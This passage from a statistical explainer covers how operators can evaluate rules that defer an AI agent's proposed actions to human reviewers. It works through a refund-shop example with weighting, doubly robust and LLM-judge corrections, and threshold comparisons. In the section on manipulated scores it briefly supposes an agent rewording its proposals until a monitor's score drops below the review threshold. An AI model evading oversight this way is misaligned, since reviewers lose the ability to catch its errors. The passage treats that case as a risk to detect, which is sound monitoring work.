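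Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) report in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that control groups like this are common in online commerce. The researchers, who worked at Booking.com, call the cost high because the company has to let some fraud succeed. A payment company needs only one of the two experiments, because an approved payment also shows what blocking it would have prevented. The shop needs both experiments, because either outcome can be missing for a refund.

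Insurers face a similar choice about which claims to investigate. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, argue that investigating only the claims with the highest predicted risk can make learning inconsistent, meaning the estimates may not approach the truth as more claims come in. They propose a randomised selection strategy instead.

### Weighting by the probability of the choice

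Manapat's factor of 20 is an example of inverse-propensity weighting, which counts each observed outcome in inverse proportion to the chance of observing it. With d₀(x) and d(x) again standing for the logging rule's and the target rule's probability of deferring, the weight of case i is

wᵢ = (1 − d(xᵢ)) / (1 − d₀(xᵢ)) if the agent's action ran

wᵢ = d(xᵢ) / d₀(xᵢ) if a reviewer took the case

and the estimated loss of the target rule is

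V̂(d) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · ℓᵢ

where n is the number of cases and ℓᵢ is the loss that occurred in case i, including the cost of any review.

To see why this works, take one case and average over the logging rule's random draw. With probability 1 − d₀ the action runs, and with probability d₀ a reviewer takes over. The average contribution of the case is

(1 − d₀) · [(1 − d) / (1 − d₀)] · ℓ(execute) + d₀ · [d / d₀] · ℓ(defer) = (1 − d) · ℓ(execute) + d · ℓ(defer)

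The propensities cancel, leaving the expected loss of that case under the target rule. Each draw reveals only one of the two losses, but over many cases the estimate is right on average. In their lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, Agarwal and Kakade (2019) prove this for any number of actions and trace the estimator to Horvitz and Thompson (1952).

For the rule that executes every refund, each of the agent's 152 low-risk errors gets a weight of 1/0.95, and each of its 40 high-risk errors gets a weight of 1/0.10. The reviewers' errors get a weight of zero because this rule never defers.

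152/0.95 + 40/0.10 = 160 + 400 = 560 errors

For the rule that defers all high-risk refunds and no others, the only high-risk errors that count are the 180 that reviewers made. The logging rule deferred high-risk refunds with probability 0.90.

152/0.95 + 180/0.90 = 160 + 200 = 360 errors

Both totals match the true ones, although the shop never ran either rule.

The calculation requires overlap, correct propensities and no hidden information. The last two conditions hold by design if a program makes the choice with its own random number and nobody overrides it. The result describes the period the log covers, and Agarwal and Kakade point out that it predicts the future only if the incoming cases stay the same.

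Weighting doesn't work without overlap between the cases that were acted on and those that were left alone. *Virtual Control Group* (2022) tested ways to estimate fraud among transactions that a company had acted on, using public data on 284,807 card payments. A mock policy acted on the 100 payments with the highest scores, with no random exceptions, and weighting was a bad choice in this test.

Propensities reconstructed afterwards are also much less dependable than recorded ones. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) checks this against a known answer. It examines tests of whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful, applied only to cases the model answered correctly. The rate over all cases was 50.7%. Weighting the correct cases by a fitted probability of being correct gave 56.4%, which removed only 23% of the error from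 selection. A more flexible model of the probability removed 34%.

### How precise the estimate is

In a real log, the error counts would vary by chance, and the weights would magnify the variation.

For the rule that executes everything, let p be the probability of execution in a risk band and q the agent's error rate there. A case contributes 1/p if the agent's action runs and is wrong, which happens with probability p · q, and otherwise contributes zero. Its contribution has mean q, mean square q/p and variance q/p − q². With the number of refunds in each band held fixed, the variance of the estimated total is

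8,000 · (0.02/0.95 − 0.02²) + 2,000 · (0.20/0.10 − 0.20²) ≈ 165 + 3,920 = 4,085

The square root of the variance is about 64 errors, so the standard error is 0.64 percentage points. The 95% interval around the estimate of 5.6% runs from about 4.3% to 6.9%. The high-risk band contains a fifth of the refunds but accounts for 96% of the variance, because the shop has only 200 outcomes there and counts each one ten times.

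Collecting more low-risk refunds would therefore hardly reduce the standard error. If the shop executed 20% of the high-risk refunds instead of 10%, the standard error would fall to 0.46 points, but the shop would make 20 more errors. Executing 5% would avoid 10 errors but raise the standard error to 0.90 points.

Rules close to the logging rule are much easier to evaluate. The estimate for deferring exactly the high-risk refunds has a standard error of 0.19 points, or 19 errors, because it relies on common choices in both bands. The estimated reduction of 32 errors, from the logging rule's 392 to 360, is more precise, with a standard error of about 8. Both totals come from the same cases, and mostly from the same outcomes, so much of the chance variation cancels when the shop subtracts one from the other. The shop can therefore be confident that the new rule makes fewer errors, even though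 it doesn't know either total precisely.

Reviewers beat the agent by 10 percentage points in the high-risk band, but a review costs the equivalent of 4 points. That leaves an advantage of 6 points, with a 95% margin of error of 5.7 points, so 200 random executions are only just enough to show that reviewing these refunds is worth the money.

These margins use an approximation that works well with many errors and less well with few. Agarwal and Kakade also give guarantees that hold for any sample size. One uses only the largest weight and would give a 95% margin of 13.6 points for executing everything, which is too wide to be useful for an error rate of 5.6%. Another also uses the variance and gives about 2 points. Manapat used the bootstrap, which redraws the rows of the log at random with replacement, perhaps 1,000 times, and repeats the calculation each time to see how much the answer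 varies.

Capping large weights is a common way to lower the variance, but it introduces bias in the cases that the logging rule was least likely to execute. If the shop capped all weights at 5, the 40 high-risk errors would count as 200, and the estimate for executing everything would fall from 560 to 360, making that option look exactly as good as the best rule.

### Self-normalised, direct and doubly robust estimates

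Plain weighting has an avoidable weakness. Suppose chance had led the shop to execute 220 high-risk refunds instead of 200, with the same error rate of 20%. There would be 44 errors, and the estimate for executing everything would rise to 600, although the agent had performed no worse. The self-normalised estimator, also known as the Hájek estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases:

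V̂_SN(d) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

In this log the weights add up to 10,200, so the estimate is 600/10,200, or 5.9%, rather than 6.0%. Normalising within each risk band would restore the correct 5.6%. The estimator needs the same assumptions as plain weighting and has a small bias that disappears as the log grows. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, credit Swaminathan and Joachims with first using it to reduce variance when learning from logged decisions. In the original refund log, the reduction is small, from 0.64 to 0.61 points.

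The sum of the weights also appears in a common measure of how much data remains after weighting, the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

For the rule that executes everything, the 7,800 executed refunds are worth about 3,500 equally weighted ones.

The direct estimator avoids weights. The analyst fits a model that predicts the agent's loss, m_agent(x), and another that predicts the loss with a reviewer, m_human(x), and then averages the predictions for the choices that the target rule would make:

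V̂_D(d) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (1 − d(xᵢ)) · m_agent(xᵢ) + d(xᵢ) · m_human(xᵢ) ]

If the models are the average error rates in each band, the estimate for executing everything is again 560, with a standard error of 0.58 points. The estimator does not require propensities, but its predictions must be right in the cases where evaluating the target rule depends on them. A model that ignores the bands and predicts 2.5% everywhere gives the manager's mistaken total of 246. More data would not help, because it would reduce the standard error without removing the bias.

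The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct estimate and corrects it with weighted prediction errors:

V̂_DR(d) = V̂_D(d) + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · (ℓᵢ − mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the model's prediction for the choice that the logging rule actually made in case i. With the bad model, the starting point is 246 errors. In the low-risk band, the model predicts 187 errors among the executed refunds, and the log contains 152. The difference of −35, divided by 0.95, gives a correction of −37. In the high-risk band, it predicts 5 errors and the log contains 40. The difference of 35, divided by 0.10, gives +351.

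246 − 37 + 351 = 560 errors

The estimate is called doubly robust because it also remains correct when the propensities are wrong, provided the outcome model is right. Suppose the analyst has a correct outcome model but believes that the logging rule executed 20% of the high-risk refunds rather than 10%. Plain weighting would give 360 errors, but the doubly robust estimate would still be 560, because the model's average prediction error in each band is zero and remains zero under the wrong weight. If the model and the propensities are both wrong, the estimate generally is too. It comes to about 385 with the bad model and the 20% propensity.

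When analysts have to estimate the propensities, the remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the propensities and the outcome model. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method that learns which treatment to give and when to leave the choice to a default or an expert. The method's guarantee includes a penalty for these errors, which becomes negligible if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). Plain weighting would need its estimated propensities to converge much faster, at a rate of n^(−1/2).

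The analyst must fit the outcome model on different cases from those used to correct its errors. Otherwise the model will have adapted to the outcomes used to detect those errors. Agarwal and Kakade describe the usual solution, which is to split the log in half, fit a model on each half, evaluate each model on the other half, and average the two results.

In the refund example, a doubly robust estimate with correct band averages has a standard error of 0.58 points, hardly better than plain weighting. The band averages don't indicate which high-risk refunds are wrong, and the weighting still multiplies that uncertainty by ten. The gain would be larger if the model's predictions distinguished good proposals from bad ones within the band.

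The correction also cannot help with choices that are absent from the log. London and Joachims analyse target rules that use actions the logging rule never took in *Offline Policy Evaluation with New Arms*. Both the direct and doubly robust estimates are then biased, the direct estimate by the model's errors for all actions and the doubly robust estimate by its errors for only the new ones.

### Correcting simulated and judged outcomes

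An operator may want to simulate the missing outcomes. A world model predicts how the agent's surroundings would respond to an action, and a language model acting as a judge predicts whether an action would have been a mistake. Either prediction can serve as m_agent(x) in the formulas above. Averaging such predictions gives a direct estimate, which has the usual weaknesses of direct estimates however realistic the simulation looks.

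*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model on logged episodes. The agent under evaluation chooses an action, the model generates a representation of the next observation, and the two alternate until the simulated episode ends. The estimate is the average predicted reward over many simulated episodes. The researchers report that this ranks agents correctly on several benchmarks, but acknowledge that errors can carry over from one step to the next. Ranking agents is easier than measuring their losses, because a model that overestimates every agent's reward by the same amount still ranks them correctly. A deferral rule needs the losses because it compares the agent with a reviewer whose outcomes come from the real world.

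Real labels for a random sample can correct the predictions. The method called prediction-powered inference averages the judge's predictions over the unlabelled cases and subtracts the judge's average error in the labelled ones:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ Ŷᵢ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

Here Ŷ is the judge's prediction and Y is the real outcome, or label. The first sum covers n cases without a label and the second covers m cases with one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimator is unbiased for any n and m, however poor the judge, provided the labelled cases were chosen purely at random. It is essentially the doubly robust estimator with the same labelling probability for every case.

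In the shop, 200 of the agent's high-risk proposals were randomly chosen to run and have real outcomes, while the other 1,800 went to reviewers and do not. Suppose a judge flags half of the wrong proposals and 5% of the right ones. It flags 14% of the 1,800, well below their true error rate of 20%. Among the 200, it flags 28 (14%), but 40 (20%) were actually wrong. The judge therefore underestimates the error rate by 6 points, and adding those to its 14% estimate for the 1,800 gives 20%.

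The judge contributes little precision, though. With the 200 outcomes alone, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and with prediction-powered inference it is 2.7. A refinement called PPI++ gives the predictions a weight λ, chosen to minimise the variance:

θ̂(λ) = (1/m) Σ Yⱼ + λ · [ (1/n) Σ Ŷᵢ − (1/m) Σ Ŷⱼ ]

The best λ here is 0.54. It lowers the standard error to 2.5 points, as much as about 64 additional real outcomes would. A judge that caught 90% of the wrong proposals with the same false alarms would lower the standard error as much as about 300 additional real outcomes would.

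The correction can go badly wrong when the labelled cases differ from the rest. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but an LLM judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Fiedler then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction, which works backwards from the judge's rates of correct verdicts on right and wrong answers, using one set of rates for both models. The corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma than Qwen, and the shared correction widened the gap. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval also excluded the true value.

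*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defends a correction of this kind and claims that it still works when the labelled and unlabelled cases differ, under a mild assumption about the judge. Fiedler's biology questions violate that assumption. A shop that checked its judge only on low-risk refunds, or on proposals from an older version of the agent, would risk violating it too.

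A larger comparison also supports correcting judges, but self-normalised weighting performed poorly in it. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used 4,961 prompts and five configurations of language models, one of them deliberately unhelpful. In 50 repetitions, the 95% intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true value, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The direct method with a corrected judge ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly, the doubly robust method 94.1%, and self-normalised weighting 38%, which is worse than guessing. The study treated GPT-5's grades as the truth, so it shows that a cheap judge can reproduce an expensive judge's average. It doesn't show that either judge's grades match human judgments.

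Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but weighting still ranked only 47% of pairs correctly. Landesberg and Narayan explain that the logged responses rarely resembled those the new configurations would typically write. Spreading the weights more evenly cannot show how good those missing responses would have been.

A deferral rule is a much easier case because it chooses between two options rather than among a vast number of possible texts. The operator's program also makes the random draw, so the propensity is known exactly. By contrast, *OTROPE* (2026), which develops doubly robust estimates for language models, notes that the probabilities of whole responses are often unavailable when a model runs behind a company's interface. But the deferral rule's advantage applies only while the agent stays the same. If the operator replaces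 the agent's model along with the rule, the proposals change too, and the problem becomes the one Landesberg and Narayan studied.

### How many cases it takes to find a rare harm

An unbiased estimate can still mislead if the losses that matter are rare. Suppose that one in 2,000 high-risk refunds, if executed, would expose the shop to a fraud costing $50,000. This adds $25 to the average loss per executed refund, compared with $10 for ordinary errors. Yet the 200 random executions have a 90% chance of containing no such fraud, in which case the estimated loss from execution would be far too low. If they did contain one, it would count as $500,000, and the estimate would be far too high.

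If each execution causes a harm with probability r, the number of executions needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

Detecting a harm that occurs once in 1,000 executions requires about 3,000 executions. If the shop randomly executed 10% of high-risk refunds, it would need 30,000 high-risk refunds to reach that number, or 150,000 refunds in all. By the same formula, if none of the 200 executions had caused the harm, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

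Measuring how often the harm occurs takes far more data than noticing it. If the agent causes it in 0.1% of cases and reviewers cause it in 0.05%, an experiment needs about 47,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

Random execution also detects a harm only by causing it. After 3/r executions, the expected number of harms is three, whatever the value of r. Three harms may be acceptable if each is a wrong refund, but not if each is a deleted production database. For severe harms, the operator has to rely on assumptions, a judge checked against real labels for milder errors, or reruns in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the agent's environment).

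### What happens to the weights over many steps

So far each case has involved one choice. A coding agent may propose 50 actions in an episode, and what it does after one deferral depends on what the reviewer decided. To estimate the loss of whole episodes under a new rule, the analyst has to multiply the weights of all the choices:

W = w₁ · w₂ · … · w_T

where T is the number of steps. The way the environment responds to each action is the same under both rules, so it cancels, and only the choice probabilities remain.

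Suppose the logging rule executes each action with probability 0.9, and the target rule executes everything. An episode can be used to evaluate the target rule only if it contains no deferrals. With 10 steps, 35% of episodes are usable, and each has a weight of 2.9. With 50 steps, only 0.5% are usable, or about 52 in a log of 10,000, and each has a weight of 194.

More generally, if the mean square of the weight at each step is 1 + v, and v is the same at every step whatever came before, the mean square of W is (1 + v)^T. It therefore grows exponentially with episode length, which Liu, Xiong and colleagues also note when explaining why they use a world model instead. The growth is slower when the two rules are similar. If the target rule executes each action with probability 0.95 instead of always, v is about 0.028, and the effective sample size for a log of 50-step episodes is about a quarter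 of the number of episodes.

Operators can avoid much of this when they design the experiment. They can randomise once per episode, as Manapat recommended for payment sessions, and apply the same deferral rule throughout. Each episode then has a single weight, but operators can use the log to compare only the rules they included. They can also pick one step at random and vary only the decision at that step. This keeps the weights small, but it measures the effect of changing one decision rather than all of them.

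Labels can also cover smaller units than the loss the operator wants to estimate. In search, for example, people grade single documents, but the measure of quality applies to a whole query. Standard prediction-powered inference cannot handle this mismatch, so *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it by reformulating the possible outputs. An agent's operator faces a similar mismatch when reviewers label single actions but the loss depends on how the episode ends. Adding up the actions' corrected error rates would not give the episode's loss, because a later action can repair an early mistake or make it worse.

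## Evaluating when the old rule never randomised

Weighting works only if every relevant choice had some chance of occurring when the log was collected, and most deferral rules don't meet that condition. They usually compute a score for each case and hand every case above a fixed threshold to a human, as Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues note in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2025). The agent never acts on those cases itself, so the log contains no outcomes of its actions there to weight.

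Suppose the refund shop had executed all 8,000 low-risk refunds and deferred all 2,000 high-risk ones. Its log would contain 160 errors by the agent and 200 by reviewers. The shop now wants to know what would happen if it stopped deferring.

### Worst-case bounds

On the 2,000 high-risk refunds, the agent could make from 0 to 2,000 errors. Executing everything would therefore produce between 160 and 2,160 errors, an error rate of 1.6% to 21.6%. Statisticians call this range the identified set, meaning all the values that fit the data and the stated assumptions. The only assumption so far is that an error rate lies between 0 and 100%.

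The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, derive them by splitting the target rule's loss into a part that the log can show and a part that it can't. Let q be the share of cases in which the target rule makes a choice that the logging rule never made in such cases. Let V_known be what all the other cases contribute to the average loss, which the analyst can estimate by weighting as before. If every single loss lies between ℓ and u, then

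V_known + q · ℓ ≤ V(d) ≤ V_known + q · u

For a rule that executes every refund, V_known is 0.016, q is 0.2, ℓ is 0 and u is 1. The width of the range is q · (u − ℓ), or 20 percentage points.

That width does not depend on the number of cases. With a million refunds instead of 10,000, the standard error of the 1.6% would fall from about 0.13 points to 0.013, but the upper limit would still be 20 points above the lower one. Two shops could have agents that do equally well on low-risk refunds, even though one agent would get every high-risk refund right and the other would get every one wrong. If both shops defer all high-risk refunds, their logs look the same, and more logging under the same rule could not show which agent is better.

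If the shop instead deferred everything, the error rate would be even more uncertain. It could be anywhere from 2% to 82%, because reviewers would have to decide 8,000 low-risk refunds of a kind they have never handled.

Worst-case bounds are valid but rarely settle which rule is better. Compared with the current rule, executing everything could do anything from preventing 200 errors to adding 1,800. If the shop counts only errors, the range will always include zero, because the agent might get all the cases it has never handled right or all of them wrong. Including review costs changes this only if deferring a case costs more than an error that is sure to happen.

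The bounds are more useful for showing how much damage a small change could do. If the shop moved its threshold to give the agent 100 more refunds, q would be 0.01 and the range would be one percentage point wide. The bounds are less useful when the loss is measured in money, because the upper limit depends on the worst possible loss rather than a typical one. Errors on 2,000 high-risk refunds could cost up to $1 million if each refund is capped at $500, and there is no upper limit if refunds are uncapped.

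### Assuming that errors change gradually with the score

Analysts often avoid such wide ranges by fitting a model to the cases they can see and extending it to the rest. Khan and colleagues object that this works only if the model extrapolates correctly, which analysts cannot confirm from the log.

For example, suppose the risk scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the shop defers at 0.8. Below the threshold, the agent's error rate is proportional to the square of the score and reaches 6% at 0.8, for an average of 2%. Above the threshold, where nobody has observed it, the rate climbs steadily from 6% to 34%, perhaps because organised fraud is concentrated there, for an average of 20%. A curve that fits the executed refunds perfectly would predict about 150 errors in the high-risk band instead of 400. The shop would conclude that the agent beats its reviewers on high-risk refunds, when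 it makes twice as many errors as they do.

Khan and colleagues replace the assumption that the model is right with a weaker one, that the true error rate cannot change too fast. Formally, they assume the average outcome is L-Lipschitz, which means that its values for two cases differ by at most L times the distance between the cases. If the logging rule executed cases like xᵢ, and the agent's error rate there is μ(xᵢ), then for a case x that the rule always deferred

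μ(xᵢ) − L · distance(x, xᵢ) ≤ μ(x) ≤ μ(xᵢ) + L · distance(x, xᵢ)

Each executed case supplies such a pair of limits, and the analyst keeps the tightest. Khan and colleagues prove that deferred cases never tighten the limits on one another, so this simple calculation gives the same answer as a large optimisation over all the cases.

In the shop, the tightest limits come from refunds right at the threshold, where the error rate is 6%. Deferred refunds score 0.1 above the threshold on average. If the error rate can change by at most 15 percentage points for each 0.1 of score, the average rate in the high-risk band is at most 6% + 15% = 21%, or 420 errors. Adding the 160 low-risk errors gives an upper limit of 580.

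The shop might also assume that the agent's error rate never falls as the risk score rises, since the score is meant to track risk. The error rate in the high-risk band is then at least 6%, or 120 errors. This assumption raises the lower limit but leaves the upper limit unchanged.

| Assumption about the agent's error rate above the threshold | Errors if every refund runs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
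| None | 160 to 2,160 | 1.6% to 21.6% |
| Never falls as the score rises | 280 to 2,160 | 2.8% to 21.6% |
| Changes by at most 15 points per 0.1 of score | 172 to 580 | 1.7% to 5.8% |
| Never falls, and rises by at most 15 points per 0.1 | 280 to 580 | 2.8% to 5.8% |
| Never falls, and rises by at most 2 points per 0.1 | 280 to 320 | 2.8% to 3.2% |

The true total is 560, so the last row is wrong. The bounds depend on how fast the error rate changes above the threshold, but the log only shows how fast it changes below. An analyst could still easily defend the row's assumption from the log, because the error rate among executed refunds never rises by more than 1.5 points per 0.1 of score, which makes a limit of 2 look cautious.

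Khan and colleagues recommend varying L to see how the conclusion depends on it. An operator can also look for the value of L at which the decision would change. On high-risk refunds, reviewers cost the shop the equivalent of a 14% error rate, of which 10 points are errors and 4 are the price of reviews. The upper limit on the agent's error rate reaches 14% when L is 8 points per 0.1, so the shop could justify ending deferral only if it had good reason to believe that the error rate rises more slowly than that. This figure is easier to debate than a model's predictions because people who know the fraud cases can judge whether it is plausible.

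Khan and colleagues stress that the features and the distance measure used to compare cases should be chosen using knowledge of the field. If the monitor gives similar scores to a damaged lamp and a forged receipt, that is a poor reason to expect similar error rates for the two kinds of case.

### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

With a fixed threshold, the log contains both kinds of outcome for nearly identical cases only near that threshold. A refund scored 0.799 runs and one scored 0.801 goes to a reviewer, although the two probably differ very little. Comparing outcomes just below and just above a cutoff is called a regression discontinuity design. Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced it in 1960 to study how public recognition affected students' chances of a scholarship.

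Palomba and colleagues apply this design to deferral and distinguish two situations by what the evaluator can see.

| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions | For all cases | Only for cases the model kept |
| Human's predictions | Only for deferred cases | Only for deferred cases |
| What the evaluator can estimate | Effect of deferral on each deferred case, and any average of these | Average effect for cases at the threshold |

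The first scenario applies when running the model again is free and harmless, as when a platform can run its hate-speech filter on posts that moderators handled. The evaluator scores the model's and the human's answers against the true label and takes the difference. This does not show how humans would have done on the cases the model kept. The true label must also come from a source other than the human. The invoice agent's bookkeeper, for example, cannot supply both the human answer and the label used to score it.

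Palomba and colleagues use the first scenario to correct a common way of reporting results. Evaluators usually report the difference in accuracy between the whole system and the model alone, which equals the effect on deferred cases multiplied by the share of cases deferred. In the refund shop, reviewers prevent 10 errors per 100 deferred refunds, but the shop defers only a fifth of its refunds, so the difference is 2 errors per 100 refunds overall.

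Agents that act usually fall under the second scenario, because the proposal's consequences are unknown unless it runs. The benefit of deferring at a threshold t is then

B(t) = lim (s↑t) E[loss | score = s] − lim (s↓t) E[loss | score = s]

The first term is the agent's average loss as the score approaches t from below, and the second is the reviewers' average loss as it approaches t from above. The analyst fits a line to the outcomes near the threshold on each side, giving more weight to closer cases, and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold. This gap is the effect of deferral only if the agent's and the reviewers' expected losses are both continuous at t, which means that nothing except the handler may change abruptly there. If refunds above 0.8 also triggered a warning to the customer, the gap would include the effect of the warning.

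### Why the estimate stops at the threshold

Suppose that reviewers err in 8% of refunds at the shop's threshold and in 12% at the top of the high-risk band, which gives their average of 10%. The agent errs in 6% at the threshold, so B(0.8) is −2 points and reviewers do slightly worse than the agent there. But reviewers lower the error rate by 10 points over the whole high-risk band, so the result at the threshold is not, on its own, a reason to end deferral.

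The estimate justifies raising the threshold a little. The best threshold for this shop, including the cost of reviews, would be 0.85. The comparison at 0.8 gives the right direction but cannot show how far to move the threshold, so the shop would have to move it in small steps and measure again after each one.

Palomba and colleagues found the same contrast. They tested seven deferral methods on one synthetic dataset and four real ones (everyday images, galaxies, offensive tweets and chest X-rays). For each method, they set the threshold so that the model kept between 10% and 90% of the cases. Because the data included human and model answers for every case, they could compute both the average effect and the effect at the threshold.

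The detailed results on the synthetic data are for the method that reached the highest accuracy. When the model kept 20% of cases, deferral raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average among the deferred cases but lowered it by 36 points at the threshold. When the model kept 60%, deferral raised accuracy at the threshold by 49 points. At 40% and 50%, the effect at the threshold was not significant, and overall accuracy was highest. This matches the theory, since at the best threshold it should make no difference who handles the next case.

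The real datasets were less informative because most of the effects at the threshold were not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues attribute this to small test sets and small differences between humans and models near the threshold. They also used a stricter standard of significance because they ran 665 tests. One exception was a gain of 35 points on the tweets for a method that kept 90% of cases. On the galaxies, the model was better than the human annotators, and several effects at the threshold were significantly negative.

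Average effects were easier to detect. Deferral significantly improved accuracy on the deferred cases in most of the real data, by as much as 21 points on the X-rays, but never on the galaxies. For the X-rays, the gain was significant for male patients but not for female patients. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral helps men but not women, which is a strong conclusion from a small sample. The test set had fewer than 900 X-rays, and the model deferred only about a fifth of them where the gain for men was largest.

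The shop would have the same difficulty. Within 0.02 of the threshold, it could compare 200 executed refunds with 200 deferred ones. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points, so the shop couldn't distinguish a 2-point disadvantage from a sizeable benefit. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take roughly 1,250 refunds on each side. A wider score range would supply more refunds, but the executed and deferred ones would be less alike.

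Data from old thresholds can extend the comparison, and Palomba and colleagues point to methods that combine data from periods or teams with different cutoffs. If the shop used to defer at 0.9, its older records show what the agent did with refunds scored between 0.8 and 0.9, where it errs on 13% of them. Only the top tenth of refunds would then lack an agent outcome, and the worst-case range for executing everything would narrow from 1.6–21.6% to 2.9–12.9%. This requires that the agent, the monitor and the customers haven't changed much since, which is doubtful if the shop moved the threshold because of a problem.

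### Checking for manipulated scores

The comparison fails if someone can choose which side of the threshold a case lands on. A customer who has learned that large claims go to a reviewer might split one claim into two. An agent that gets another attempt after each deferral might reword its proposal until the score drops. The refunds just below 0.8 would then include high-risk ones with artificially low scores, and the comparison would understate the agent's performance at the threshold.

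Manipulation usually leaves too many cases just on the favourable side of the cutoff. If scores are evenly spread, the shop expects about 100 refunds between 0.79 and 0.80 and about 100 between 0.80 and 0.81. Chance alone would rarely produce a split more uneven than 114 to 86. If the shop found 130 below 0.80 and 70 above, it should investigate before trusting any estimate.

Two further checks look for jumps where there should be none. The first compares refunds just below and just above the threshold on facts settled before the rule was applied, such as the age of the customer's account or the price of the item. These facts should not differ between the two groups. The second repeats the analysis at made-up thresholds, such as 0.7, where the handler doesn't change and the error rate should not jump.

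Palomba and colleagues ran a density check and a test with made-up thresholds on all five datasets. The galaxy data failed both, which casts doubt on the negative effects found there. Nobody had manipulated the galaxy scores, but most were bunched around a single value, so a tiny change in score went with a large change in accuracy. A language-model monitor could cause the same problem if it mostly gives round scores such as 0.8 and 0.9. Three of the other datasets also failed the density check at some thresholds, and only the tweets passed it at every threshold.

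They also tried a random coin toss as a placebo outcome. The toss can expose a faulty estimator but not a manipulated score, because it is unrelated to who ended up on which side. Passing all these checks doesn't prove continuity. Palomba and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst can refute the assumption but never verify it.

### When experts' agreement supplies the label

In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) propose filling in some of the missing labels with the experts' own decisions where the experts agree. They observe that overlap often fails because experts find a case easy. For example, if every judge detains people charged with murder, nobody observes what those defendants would have done on release, but the judges' agreement may be informative.

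Their method first fits a model that predicts the human decision. When the model predicts less than a 5% chance of the decision that would reveal an outcome, the analyst records the outcome the experts evidently expected. For the other cases, the analyst keeps the observed outcomes and can weight the cases to correct for the remaining selection.

They tested the method on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and if they don't investigate a call, the county doesn't learn whether the child is later placed outside the home. On the real data, the added labels made no difference to overall performance, probably because the model could confidently predict very few of the decisions not to investigate. The labels helped a lot on partly synthetic data, but the researchers had built those data so that experts were right about every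 call they confidently screened out. The test therefore shows that the method works if its main assumption holds.

A second difficulty is that most logs record only one expert's decision per case. If one reviewer handles all jewellery refunds and refuses every one, the model will confidently predict refusal, even though no other reviewer has judged these cases. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) address this with influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one expert's cases counted slightly more. They accept a case as consistent only if the prediction doesn't depend on one or a few experts.

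The researchers used real vital signs to simulate 20 experts deciding which emergency patients need priority. The outcome available for training was hospital admission, which misses some patients who need priority but aren't admitted. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who needs priority above a random one who doesn't (0.5 is chance). Using consistent decisions as labels helped, or at least did no harm, when some experts were partly wrong or biased but did not all share the same fixed error.

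| Simulated experts | AUC, trained on outcomes only | AUC, with consistent decisions as labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable on most patients, random on the rest | 0.796 | 0.858 |
| Reliable on most patients, mostly wrong on the rest | 0.796 | 0.860 |
| Half of them turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All of them turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One sees 95% of women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.801 |
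| All of them turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.602 |

In the last row, the experts agree perfectly and are wrong about every woman who needs priority. The method copies their bias and produces a far worse model than training on outcomes alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking how much the added labels change the rate at which the model selects each group. The gap between women's and men's selection rates changed by 59 percentage points in the failure case and by 10 to 21 in the other biased cases. A large change may indicate bias but doesn't prove it, because the groups might really differ. The main simulations have no missing outcomes. They show that expert agreement can correct a poor outcome measure, which is a related but different problem from filling in missing outcomes.

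The argument applies only partly to an agent. In bail and child welfare, the experts' decisions determine which outcomes are missing. With a fixed threshold, a program determines this, and a high score doesn't mean that experts agree. Expert reviewers then decide what to do with the proposals the program deferred.

Suppose the gate on the agent that proposes deleting old files defers 2,000 proposals, and reviewers refuse all 300 that would touch a backup. Counting those 300 as errors raises the lower bound on the agent's error rate on deferred proposals from 0 to 15%, which might be enough to justify keeping the gate. However, the log would look the same if reviewers refused every such deletion because of a company policy that nobody has questioned in years.

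Agreement to approve a command is weaker evidence than agreement to refuse it, because refusing takes more effort than clicking through a prompt. Users of Claude Code approve more than 90% of permission prompts, so a method that treated 90% agreement as consistency could label almost every command safe. The method of De-Arteaga and colleagues lets the analyst use just one of the two decisions as a label, and for an agent this should normally be refusal.

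### Choosing among the methods

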